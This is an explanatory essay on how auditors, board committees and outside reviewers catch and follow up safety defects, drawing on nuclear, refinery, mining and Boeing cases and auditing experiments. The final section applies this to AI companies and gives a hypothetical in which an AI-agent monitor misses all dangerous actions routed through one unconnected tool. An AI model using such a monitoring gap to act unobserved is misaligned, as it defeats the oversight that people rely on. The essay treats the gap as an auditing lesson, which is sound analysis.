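Staff surveys had already proved a poor guide. In January 2002, 89% of staff surveyed agreed that they could raise safety or quality concerns without fear of retaliation, up from 73% in 1999. Two months later the nozzle tipped over, and the plant's worst damage was discovered. By August the figure had fallen to 72%, perhaps because staff had become more afraid or more honest about their fear.

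The NRC tested the reforms with a team of eleven inspectors and contractors, who examined several hundred problems at the plant over ten months. NRC (2004) reported that QA's assessments had generally found problems similar to those the inspectors found. This is good evidence that the auditors were now detecting weaknesses in the corrective action programme. But the company had not resolved QA's findings promptly or effectively enough to prevent the deficiencies the inspectors found.

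The pattern of 1999 had partly returned, even with the regulator watching and the plant shut down. In one case, FENOC's own analysis showed that certain settings in a cooling-water system were inadequate, but its engineers accepted them. The NRC had pointed out the problem in an earlier inspection. The inspectors identified 29 violations in all. Each deficiency was of very low safety significance, and the NRC considered the programme good enough for a restart.

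The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, with conditions. Its *EA-03-214* required annual independent assessments of operations, engineering, corrective actions and safety culture for five years. These gave the company a regular outside check on its auditors as well as its managers. At the end of 2004 the plant still had a large backlog. After an assessment of its engineering, FENOC promised to classify about 550 unsorted proposals for engineering changes.

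The NRC's 2005 inspection was more encouraging. Inspectors found that the plant's audits and self-assessments were effective at finding deficiencies in the corrective action programme. Analyses of significant problems were thorough, and corrections were generally adequate, with minor exceptions. The auditors probably deserve part of the credit, but the plant also had new managers, compulsory outside assessments and a regulator with good reason to keep checking.

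## Whether reporting to the board makes auditors more candid

The safety engineers at Davis-Besse agreed to a delay that they seemed to have doubts about, and nobody can now establish whether they would have objected if they had reported to the directors. Researchers have studied the general question with experiments. They typically give auditors a description of an imaginary company, tell some that they report to management and others that they report to directors, and compare their answers. Nearly all of this work comes from corporate auditing, where the directors sit on the board's audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts and auditors.

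The professional view is that auditors are most objective when they report to the top. *Internal audit quality and resistance to pressure*, a study of internal auditors, describes this as the head of audit reporting to the organisation's highest authority on matters such as the audit plan and its results. The argument is largely about retaliation: auditors have less to fear from managers if a board committee hires, pays and dismisses the head of audit, as de Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam (2011) summarise it in *Internal Audit Involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*. Schuett's scheme for AI developers relies on the same idea, because a head of audit can help directors judge an executive's risk report only by being frank with them.

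### Why auditors may be wary of directors

Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this idea on 172 experienced internal auditors and found the opposite. The researchers varied the level of fraud risk and whether the auditors would report to management or to the audit committee. Auditors rated the risk lower when they reported to the committee, and they felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the committee than to management.

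Auditors have some reason to be more hesitant about taking a suspicion to the board than to a manager. With a manager, an auditor can discuss it privately and may hear an innocent explanation. Once the directors know, the suspicion is an accusation that the auditor can't easily withdraw. The managers will probably find out who made it, and the auditor still has to work with them. Although the committee can protect the auditor's salary, it can't make colleagues cooperate.

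The experiment doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. Auditors might have exaggerated the risk when reporting to management instead of understating it when reporting to the committee, although the threat they felt makes understatement more likely. Norman and colleagues also tested whether breaking the fraud risk down into parts would help auditors, but this did not bring the expected benefits.

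A company can reduce the threat by automatically sending some findings to the directors, much as Point Beach sent recorded disagreements to its offsite committee. If the directors hear of every failed valve test, no auditor has to choose to accuse anyone.

Ordinary control failures may also be easier than fraud to report to directors. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), Gramling and Schneider asked internal auditors to assess either a defect in one process or a poor "tone at the top", the example set by a company's leaders. They also varied whether management or the audit committee had more influence over the auditors. When management did, auditors were somewhat less likely to call the process defect a material weakness, the accounting term for a serious flaw in controls.

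But auditors were less willing to apply the same label to a poor tone at the top. Gramling and Schneider warned that auditors who answer to the committee may under-report weaknesses in the committee itself. Similarly, *Internal Auditors' Evaluation of Fraud Factors in Planning an Audit* (2008) reported that auditors doing due diligence (the kind of check a company makes before buying another) linked the quality of the audit committee to the risk of fraud, while auditors in a self-assessment role did not.

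A safety audit unit that reports to a board committee cannot easily tell the directors that the committee is asking the wrong questions. An outsider can do this more easily, which is a good reason to hire one. FENOC hired Darrell Eisenhut, for example, to assess its review board.

### Auditors who expect to become managers

Many companies use internal audit as a training ground, where staff work briefly before moving into management. Most Fortune 500 companies rotated their auditors in this way, according to an Institute of Internal Auditors report cited in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015). Auditors on such a rotation may soon want a job from the people they audit, even if the audit report goes to the board.

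*An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) examines how these career plans interact with the reporting line. In the experiment, 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry considered a major investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. The auditors rated the business risks and then made a recommendation.

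When the audit department was a training ground, auditors who reported to management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted than auditors who reported to the committee did. Otherwise, the ratings did not differ significantly by reporting line. Reporting to the committee therefore seemed to protect ratings from management's influence when auditors had most reason to please managers.

The recommendations followed a different pattern. Auditors in training-ground departments were more favourable to the investment, as management wanted. Auditors were also more favourable when reporting to the committee than to management, which the researchers had not expected. Directors who read only the recommendation could have missed doubts that appeared in the risk ratings, so they should ask for the ratings as well.

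Giving directors more power over auditors' careers can backfire. In an experiment with 74 internal auditors, Rose, Rose and Norman (2013, *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*) found that those who expected to become senior managers were more likely to side with management's aggressive policies on when to record revenue. Empowering the audit committee made the auditors even less objective.

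This seems to contradict the protective effect that Hoos and colleagues found. However, as they describe the earlier experiment, the board's extra power was control over auditors' promotion to senior management. The reward was still a management job, and auditors may have thought directors would prefer candidates who got on with executives. The result is weak evidence of how auditors who plan to stay in auditing would behave if the board controlled their pay and dismissal. Koonce (2013), in *Discussion of ‘Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised’*, also asked whether the experiment reflected how companies work and whether an experiment was a suitable method.

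Eller (2014), in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management*, tested whether auditors would report a fraud. They were less likely to report it if the company was grooming them for management. Their willingness was the same whether the fraud involved 1% or 30% of the company's net income. The auditors recognised a duty to report in every case, so ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain their reluctance. But they did not expect reporting a large fraud to hurt them more personally when management jobs were at stake, so the experiment didn't fully confirm that ambition was the reason.

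Christ and colleagues found similar evidence in real companies. They interviewed 11 heads of audit and two audit committee chairmen, then tested their ideas on company data. Companies that rotated auditors into management had significantly lower-quality financial reporting. The difference was smaller where the audit department had stable leadership or the committee supervised it closely. Companies that rotate auditors may also differ in other ways, so the data cannot prove that rotation lowered the quality of reporting.

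In a later experiment, Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, asked experienced internal auditors in the United States and India to assess fraud and control risks in a case. The auditors in the case reported either to the chair of the audit committee or to the chief financial officer. Under both reporting lines, auditors using internal audit as a training ground for management gave ratings similar to those of career auditors.

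A company that rotates its auditors can at least watch them more closely. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* lists the Institute of Internal Auditors' safeguards for the head of audit. The audit committee should help choose and evaluate this person, and pay particular attention to audits of the department that he or she came from and expects to rejoin.

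### When auditors have to report their own mistakes

De Zwaan and colleagues wanted to know whether a close relationship with a strong committee would help auditors admit to a problem they had helped to cause. They sent a questionnaire to 300 certified internal auditors in Australia, and 117 replied.

The questionnaire described Tim, the chief internal auditor of a construction company. One of his staff discovers a serious breakdown in the procedures for managing risk in contract specifications. Company policy requires Tim to report it to the audit committee, but he could quietly fix the procedures instead. Participants rated how likely he was to report it, from 1 to 9. The researchers asked about Tim because people tend to answer sensitive questions more honestly when they are not about themselves.

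In some versions Tim had only evaluated the company's risk procedures. In others he had told the risk officer which kinds to adopt, and had insisted on several cheaper ones. The committee was also stronger in some versions than in others. The stronger committee was fully independent, met at least six times a year, spoke to Tim privately and took an active part in hiring, dismissing and paying auditors. The weaker one met twice a year, had never met the auditors privately, and tended to leave their staffing and budget to the general manager.

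| Tim's role | Stronger committee | Weaker committee |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated the procedures | 7.11 | 7.30 |
| Helped choose the procedures | 5.32 | 5.06 |

Tim's involvement lowered the average rating by about two points, but the strength of the committee made almost no difference (p = 0.93). The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Judging by the published averages and their spread, a stronger committee could have raised or lowered the rating by up to about 0.8 points.

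A strong committee may have had two effects that cancelled out. Tim might trust it to treat him fairly but also expect it to be less tolerant of his mistakes. De Zwaan and colleagues considered this possibility but thought it unlikely. The participants also doubted that either committee would discover the breakdown by itself, giving the stronger one an average of 3.83 out of 9 and the weaker one 3.32, so Tim could probably keep quiet without being caught.

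Tim was supposed to report to the audit committee in every version of the experiment, which compared a strong committee with a weak one. It therefore doesn't show that he would have been just as candid if he had reported to management.

### Which results conflict

The clearest conflict is between Norman and colleagues, whose auditors gave the committee lower risk ratings, and Gramling and Schneider, whose auditors judged a process defect somewhat more severely when the committee had more influence. The results may differ because fraud implicates particular people, while a process can fail without anyone behaving badly. This would also explain why auditors hesitated to criticise the tone at the top, but it is a guess, because neither experiment compared fraud with a purely technical fault.

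The evidence on training grounds conflicts too. Earlier experiments found an effect and Chacko did not, but he did not repeat any of them exactly. His participants rated fraud and control risks, whereas participants in the study by Hoos and colleagues took sides in a dispute between managers and directors. Ambition may matter more when an auditor knows what a future boss wants to hear. Overall, the evidence still favours career auditors, though the size of their advantage is uncertain.

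The Australian result is compatible with the other findings. A better committee may protect an auditor from angry managers without making it less embarrassing for the auditor to admit a mistake. To avoid that embarrassment, the company needs to assign a different auditor to the control.

### Formal reporting lines and real influence

A company can say that its auditors report to the audit committee while leaving managers in charge of them. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016) cites earlier research in which 96% of chief internal auditors agreed that they reported to the audit committee. If nearly every company has this formal reporting line, it can't explain why some audit departments are better than others.

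Even so, a formal reporting line to the board may reassure outsiders. In *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention*, James surveyed lending officers, who thought in-house auditors gave less protection against fraudulent accounts if they reported to senior management than if they reported solely to the audit committee. The survey measured lenders' perceptions, so it doesn't show whether reporting to the committee makes auditors more candid.

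*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* used a better measure of independence. The researchers surveyed 189 chief internal auditors at large American companies and compared the committee's influence over several aspects of audit work with management's. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the audit staff, which is only a rough guide to skill, and compared both measures with the quality of each company's financial reporting.

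Auditors were effective monitors of financial reporting only when they were both independent and competent. This fits the arithmetic of an audit, in which the share of defects that directors hear about is the share auditors detect multiplied by the share of those they report candidly. Suppose auditors detect 10% of defects and report half of those candidly. Perfect candour would raise the share that directors hear about from 5% to 10%. If auditors detected 70%, it would raise that share from 35% to 70%.

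Competence can also help auditors resist pressure to remove findings. FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* describes an IT director at a major American retailer who wanted key findings about technical controls deleted from a report before its release. The head of audit reported them anyway, and said confidence in the quality of the work had helped to settle the dispute.

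### Paying auditors from a central pool

The best evidence on auditors' pay and assignment comes from real pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial there at 473 industrial plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid an outside firm to measure its pollution and send a report to both the plant and the state regulator.

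Many of the reports were false. The researchers had independent engineers repeat the measurements at some of the plants and found that 29% of the audit readings wrongly showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

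The researchers chose about half of the plants at random for a new system, in which each plant was assigned an auditor by lottery and the auditor was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

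Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst readings.

Auditors reported more truthfully because the terms were different, not because more honest firms had taken over the work. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports on plants under one system with its reports on plants under the other.

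This result helps explain the experiments on reporting lines. Gujarat's auditors already reported to an authority above the plants, but the plants could still choose a more lenient auditor the next year. Changing who receives a report may therefore achieve little if the people being audited still control the auditor's income. AI companies face a similar problem when they choose and pay their own external auditors.

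The trial can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced all its parts together. They think the parts strengthened one another. For example, an auditor chosen by lottery could still take a bribe unless someone rechecked the readings. They also found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own, but that evidence did not come from random assignment.

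Changing auditors every few years is probably not enough to make them candid. Under Gujarat's old rules, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. Regular changes may also do harm. A 2015 paper in the Accounting Review, as reported by Thomson Reuters, found that requiring auditors to be sceptical lost its benefit, or even backfired, when auditors rotated between clients.

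### From fraud and pollution to safety controls

The Gujarat method should work well for safety controls that a second person can test. For example, another team could retest a random sample of the relief valves that the auditors passed. The retest should come soon after the audit, because a valve that fails a year later may have worked when the auditor checked it.

The method is much harder to apply to judgements. The engineers at Davis-Besse had to decide whether the plant could safely put off changing the structure above the reactor. No second measurement could have shown within a couple of weeks whether they were right. A company could ask a second group to make the same judgement without seeing the first answer, but both groups can share a mistaken assumption.

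Auditors may be less afraid of accusing someone when they report safety defects than when they report fraud, since a valve can rust without any dishonesty. But some defects clearly result from a manager's decision. An auditor at Cooper who reported the overdue circuit breakers would have had to say that the owner had ended the maintenance programme early. Norman and colleagues' result is more relevant to a finding like that than to an ordinary equipment fault.

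The findings about careers probably apply better to safety audits, because auditors have much the same ambitions whether they audit invoices or pumps. The Australian experiment is also fairly close to a safety audit, because Tim's problem was a serious non-financial breakdown that external auditors were unlikely to notice. An engineer who chose a cheap relief valve could be just as reluctant to report that it sticks.

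None of the experiments with imaginary companies put participants' jobs at risk, which Gramling and Schneider list as a limitation of their study. An auditor who could lose a promotion might be much less candid than one filling in a questionnaire, or might be more reassured by the directors' support. The Gujarat trial involved real money and real reports, but its auditors were outside contractors who visited a plant for about three days a year and did not work alongside the people they criticised.

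A company with several plants could still copy parts of the trial for its own staff. Head office could assign auditors to plants at random and pay them from its own budget. It should be careful with bonuses, because auditors who earn more for each defect have a reason to report trivial ones. In Gujarat, auditors earned the bonus for matching an independent measurement, so an accurate report earned them the same amount whether or not the plant was clean.

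## Whether audit findings lead to repairs

The plants in Gujarat had reason to fear the regulator if they ignored an accurate audit. A company's own auditors rarely have such power behind them, so a repair depends on the manager who receives the finding and on whether anyone more senior notices if the manager does nothing.

Official investigators have examined how this process failed at the oil company BP, at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand and at the aircraft maker Boeing. The record is most complete for BP because an independent panel read successive audit reports from each of its American refineries.

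### Overdue tests at BP's refineries

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170 in March 2005. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP commissioned the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker. The panel examined how BP managed process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions) at all five of its American refineries, but did not investigate the explosion itself.

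American rules required an audit of process safety every three years. BP assembled a new team for each audit, mostly from experienced staff elsewhere in the company, and gave them no formal training in auditing. The teams usually had one working week at a refinery. The panel's consultants later found problems at two refineries, Whiting in Indiana and Toledo in Ohio, that an earlier audit had missed.

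But the auditors did find a great deal of equipment that nobody had tested or inspected on time.

| Refinery | Overdue in an earlier audit | Overdue in the next audit |
|---|---|---|
| Carson, California | 650 relief valves and 62 pressure vessels (2002) | 134 relief valves and 166 pressure vessels (2005) |
| Toledo, Ohio | 44 relief valves (2001) | 54 relief valves and 77 personnel protection monitors (2004) |
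| Whiting, Indiana | More than 10% of relief valves (2001) | 100 relief valves and 534 alarm components (2003) |
| Texas City, Texas | "A large number" of relief systems, alarms, vessels and tanks (2001) | Relief valves, vessels, tanks and piping, number not given (2004) |

The fifth refinery, Cherry Point in Washington state, also had dozens of overdue valves, vessels and tanks in 2002.

The panel said that staff often worked hard to clear overdue items after an audit but did not fix what had made them late. Suppose a refinery has 1,200 relief valves and must test each one every four years. That makes 300 tests a year, but its technicians have time for only 250, so the backlog grows by 50 a year. An audit finds 150 overdue valves, and the manager brings in contractors who test them all within a month. The manager can truthfully report that the work is done, but the auditors will find another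 150 overdue valves when they return three years later. To stop the backlog from growing again, the refinery needs enough technicians for 300 tests a year.

Some refineries closed findings without doing the work. Auditors at Cherry Point reported in 2002 that nobody had tested the fire-water systems in two units. The refinery marked the finding as closed, but the systems were still untested in 2005. The auditors wrote that the refinery had closed it "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance". At Carson, staff closed findings once they had a plan for the work.

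This was easy to do because each refinery set its own deadlines and decided when it had met them. The audit report went to the refinery manager and local safety staff, and BP gave them little guidance on what to do next. Nobody independent of the refinery checked the corrections until the next audit. BP expected refineries to close the most serious findings, which were breaches of the law or of company rules, by that audit, so even a serious defect could wait three years. The panel's consultants also thought that the auditors had classed several breaches as less serious.

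BP's managers knew about the problem. The company's internal auditors reviewed its safety audits each year, and for three years in a row they criticised how BP closed findings. In 2005 they wrote that there appeared to be "little consequence for failure to close actions". After a 2004 audit, managers of the refining and marketing division had promised to clear the backlog by April 2005. By the middle of that year, the refining business still had 2,378 open actions, of which about 760 (almost 32%) were overdue.

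Even a prompt repair could be too narrow. Some relief valves have a thin metal disk beneath them that bursts when the pressure in the vessel gets too high. The disk responds to the difference in pressure between its two sides, so if a disk designed to burst at 100 pounds per square inch has a pressure of 30 above it, the vessel has to reach 130 to burst it. In March 2006 the panel's consultants found excess pressure above disks at Whiting and immediately told BP, which warned its other refineries.

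In June, the consultants found a related defect at Texas City that the refinery had missed. In November, state inspectors alleged faults with four disks or their gauges in another unit at Whiting, weeks after Whiting had investigated its disks. BP had reacted quickly to the first report, but it had apparently not checked every similar disk properly.

### What BP's directors saw

The Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee of BP's board oversaw safety and received an annual report compiled in stages. Each refinery manager wrote a report, the refining business combined these, the refining and marketing division added its other businesses, and head office combined the divisions' reports. The panel found that figures for individual refineries disappeared when the refining business combined the managers' reports.

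Suppose a company has five refineries with 1,000 relief valves each. Four have 1% of their valves overdue for testing and the fifth has 20%. The combined figure is 4.8%, which gives little sign of the serious problem at the fifth refinery. If the other four clear their backlogs the next year while the fifth's rises to 22%, the combined figure falls to 4.4%. The directors would read that testing had improved, although it had got worse at the most dangerous refinery.

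BP's reports to the committee also relied on injury rates. The report for 2002 recorded a 20% fall in the rate of injuries that kept people off work. The report for 2005, the year of the explosion, described performance outside Texas City as consistent with the company's historical improvement. But most injuries come from accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which have little to do with the condition of equipment such as relief valves.

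A lack of explosions is weak evidence of safety. Suppose neglected maintenance doubles a refinery's chance of a major explosion from 2% to 4% a year. It still has an 82% chance of getting through the next five years without one, compared with 90% before. If the refinery also installs better handrails and trains its drivers, injuries could fall every year even though the risk of an explosion has doubled.

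The committee's report for 2002 said that head office would monitor overdue inspections and leaks. Later reports did not give the results, which would have been better figures than those the committee received. Overdue inspections at Whiting and leaks at Toledo were increasing at the time. A director with no engineering knowledge could have compared two annual reports and asked management for the figures it had promised.

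The report for 2003 did record a fall in major incidents related to the condition of equipment, from 63 to 37. Chance alone would not often produce such a large fall, which weakens the panel's objection that process accidents are too rare for a one-year change to mean much. Under-reporting is a more serious concern. The panel thought BP's American refineries probably failed to report some incidents and near misses, so the lower count might partly reflect missing reports.

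The directors also heard bad news. The committee's reports described serious incidents at several refineries, and the report for 2004 said that breaches of basic safety rules were still widely tolerated, with no material improvement. Clearer figures would have helped, but the directors already had grounds to ask why the problem had lasted another year.

The panel criticised the board for not ensuring that managers put an effective process safety system in place. But it was poorly placed to judge how hard the directors had questioned management, because it never spoke to the board and saw only the committee's reports and parts of its minutes. It also left open whether executives never received warnings about particular refineries or received them but did not respond effectively. Better reports can solve the first problem, but the second requires someone willing to hold the executives to account.

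### BP's new audit group and the Deepwater Horizon

After Texas City, BP gave the audits to a new group outside the refining business. About half of its auditors would come from outside BP, and all would receive external training. They would spend ten days on fieldwork at each refinery, about twice as long as before, and would choose sites based on risk and past performance.

The group would also track its findings and verify that refineries had dealt with them. If a refinery was late, the matter would go to senior refining managers, the head of the refining and marketing division and BP's chief executive. This was a big improvement on letting each refinery judge its own repairs. But the process BP described ended with the chief executive, so directors might still not hear about a repair he had allowed to run late.

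The panel expected the changes to greatly improve BP's audits if the company made and sustained them. It also recommended that the board hire an independent monitor to report to the board every year for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. Such a director would make the monitor's reports more useful, because the board would have someone who could tell whether management's response made sense.

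In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) concluded that BP had developed a robust system for managing risk after Texas City, but that the well had not benefited from it. BP was still introducing the system while it planned and drilled the well. It had not used its process for assessing major accident risks there, and had not extended the system to contracted rigs, although its own rules required this.

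The Deepwater Horizon belonged to a contractor, Transocean. In 2008, BP managers proposed dividing responsibility for each safety barrier between BP and its drilling contractors, but BP never did so. Without a clear division, each company can assume that a repair is the other's job.

Auditors had visited the rig in 2009. The website Ships and Oil reported that one audit found many alarm conditions on the driller's fire and gas panel that would have stopped it from working. The website also reported that staff had bypassed many of the rig's alarms and detectors to avoid waking people. Its account is weaker evidence than an official investigation, but if it is right, the auditors needed to retest the panel after any repair and find out why the crew tolerated so many disabled alarms.

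The accident suggests that a company can reform one part of its business and leave another exposed, but it is poor evidence of how well BP's new group audited refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) also warned that rule changes after the accident had not gone far enough and that a culture of minimal compliance continued offshore.

### Pike River's directors waited to be told

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine and 29 men died. The mine's board had a health, safety and environment committee. But none of the directors seems to have had experience of underground coal mining, according to the 2012 report of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy. The board's audit committee monitored the company's finances.

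Four days before the explosion at the Pike River mine, the mine manager told the board that methane was more a daily nuisance than a significant problem. *Pike River mine disaster*, a Human Factors 101 analysis that draws on the Commission's report, describes the board as reactive and says it assumed that managers would tell it about problems. Workers and deputies, the officials who supervise safety underground, had already given many warnings of a possible catastrophe, according to Fastmarkets' *Pike River tragedy caused by poor management*.

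The information existed, but the directors relied on a manager to pass it on. They could have asked for the deputies' written reports, or for a list of every shift in the past month when methane had exceeded the safe limit. Gas readings alone would not have been enough, because the Commission found faults in the gas monitoring as well as the ventilation, as Caruana reported in *Pike report passes damning indictment on management neglect*. The board needed a ventilation engineer from outside the mine to take new measurements and report directly to the directors.

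The Commission believed mining should have stopped until the company could manage the risks properly. World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* quotes the Commission's conclusion that the drive to produce coal before the mine was ready created the conditions for the disaster.

RNZ (2012) reported that the Commission's 16 recommendations included more responsibility for directors, a new government agency for health and safety, and union-appointed check inspectors with the power to close an unsafe mine. An inspector with that power can act without persuading a manager or waiting for the next board meeting. A mistaken closure could cost the company a lot of money, but the inspector can also prevent an imminent explosion.

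### Boeing's missing records

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing in their legal duty of oversight, and in September 2021 a Delaware judge let most of the case go ahead. She held that the shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board had no mechanisms for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the two (The D&O Diary, 2021).

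The court never tested these allegations at trial. The board agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra. The judge relied heavily on the board's documents. The law firm Weil (2021) quoted her view that, if the documents Boeing produced contained no evidence in the directors' favour, it was reasonable to infer that none existed. This inference makes sense early in a lawsuit, but directors who discussed safety without recording it would look no better than directors who never discussed it.

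Boeing's factories had a different problem with records. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit flew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 about six minutes after take-off. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, had removed the panel during a repair four months earlier and not put back the bolts that held it in place.

ConsumerAffairs' *NTSB finds Boeing failures caused door plug blowout on 737 Max 9* reported that Boeing's quality inspectors at Renton never checked the panel because workers had not properly documented the job. BP, by contrast, had records of overdue tests but did too little about them.

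Despite repeated signs of trouble, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had not dealt effectively with problems in Boeing's record-keeping and handling of parts, according to Airport Industry-News. Boeing also had a voluntary safety management system that should have identified such risks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, concluded in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that the system had been inadequate for the previous two years and lacked formal FAA oversight.

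To find unrecorded jobs, auditors have to start from the factory floor. They could watch 50 randomly chosen jobs in which workers open or remove a part, and then look for the record of each one. If workers fail to record 5% of such jobs, and being watched doesn't change what they do, the auditors have a 92% chance of finding at least one unrecorded job.

An outside panel of experts, which Congress had ordered in 2020, reported on Boeing's safety culture seven weeks after the accident. It found that employees who checked the company's planes doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, 2024). Some of these employees carry out checks on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised the management of their unit, and the experts thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, according to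 Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024).

The experts made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA accepted them all in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) and said it was tracking the completion of each. That should stop Boeing from quietly dropping one. But Boeing can complete a recommendation to train its workers by holding a course, even if some of them still don't record the jobs they do.

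In June 2025, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements but that more needed to be done (OPB, 2025). Her opinion is some evidence of progress because her agency had spent 17 months investigating the company, but repeated checks on the factory floor would be stronger evidence.

### Following a finding until the repair works

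The failures at BP suggest how a company should handle an audit finding. Suppose auditors find 150 overdue relief valves at a refinery, and 12 of them protect vessels that could cause a major explosion. The company would give the refinery manager 30 days to test the 12 and six months to test the rest. If a test couldn't wait for a planned shutdown, the manager would have to lower the pressure in the vessel or stop the unit.

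The manager can't extend the repair deadline alone. The first extension needs the agreement of an executive above the refinery level, who has to give written reasons. A second goes to the board committee, which sees the name of the refinery, the equipment at risk and the number of days the repair is late. A company-wide average would not show these details.

The committee can't read about every late repair. If it had received BP's 760 or so overdue actions in 2005, it might have missed the few whose delay could lead to an explosion, because many others concerned training courses and out-of-date documents. If 2% of the actions were that serious, the committee would have had about 15 to follow and could have discussed each one. The auditors should decide which actions are serious enough to report to the committee, because managers have an interest in keeping the list short.

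Strict deadlines can also encourage false closures. A manager who will be in trouble for missing a 30-day deadline may close a finding with a promise, as Cherry Point did with its fire-water tests. So the auditors should decide when to close a finding. Before closing the one on the 150 valves, they should see the test results and then wait until the refinery has tested every newly due valve on time for, say, six months. That would show whether it had fixed the cause of the backlog.

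This system takes time that auditors could spend looking for new defects. It is still worthwhile if managers regularly leave serious defects unrepaired, because another audit would only add to the backlog. The BP panel found that the company conducted plenty of audits and reviews but repeatedly fell short in following up on them.

### Successful boards leave little record

Governments order inquiries after disasters. If directors make a refinery test its valves and this prevents an explosion, nobody investigates, and the only record may be a line in confidential minutes. So these inquiries, like the one at Davis-Besse, cannot show how often boards fail or whether a safety committee usually helps.

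The BP panel avoided part of this problem because it examined all five refineries. The other four had not had an explosion like the one at Texas City, but they too had overdue inspections, repeated findings or both. Texas City's backlog was dangerous, but an inquiry that looked only at that refinery might have wrongly concluded that the backlog set it apart.

The comparison also suggests that a good safety culture is less protective than one might hope. The panel described Cherry Point as having a very positive, open and trusting environment, but the refinery had closed findings on the basis of a promise. Even if people there were willing to talk about problems, someone still had to test the fire-water systems.

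Better evidence would come from ordinary years at many companies. Researchers could compare how long serious audit findings take to fix when late repairs go to the board and when they stay with management. They would need audit records and board minutes, which companies usually keep private. The Boeing ruling at least gives directors a reason to record what they asked about safety and what managers did in response.

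## How AI companies divide the work of checking their controls

AI companies have begun to adopt the kinds of bodies that BP and the nuclear operators already had: board committees, internal teams that check controls, and outside reviewers. In September 2026, the leaders of six American companies signed a public commitment to have all three. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a useful example because court testimony and an agreement with two state governments have revealed details about its board that companies often keep private.

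### The four layers of the White House Accord

The commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", but as the National Law Review explains, it creates no legal duties, no agency supervises it, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits.

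| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Closest equivalent in older industries |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking into systems | Relief valves, alarms and the people who run them |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | QA department or specialised audit unit |
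| External auditor or evaluator | Get an independent assessment of whether the controls work | Outside inspectors and reviewers |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that managers fix problems | Board safety committee |

One clear advantage of the fourth layer over BP's arrangement is the range of reports the committee receives. Under the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), these come from the people who operate the controls and from both the internal and the external auditors, whereas BP's directors relied on an annual summary that managers had condensed.

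But the accord does not specify who appoints the head of the internal team or sets that person's pay. That matters because Gujarat's pollution auditors often wrote false reports while the plants they audited chose and paid them. The internal team must also both check the controls and make sure problems are fixed, and these two jobs can conflict. It remains an auditor if it only tracks and retests repairs, but not if it designs them.

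A hypothetical company shows how the layers could work together. It uses AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Its main control is a monitor that reads what the agents do and raises an alert if an action looks dangerous. The agents can act through five software tools, and the internal team imitates 40 dangerous actions through each. The monitor catches 160 of the 200, but this 80% average hides that all 40 misses come from one tool, which nobody had connected to the monitor.

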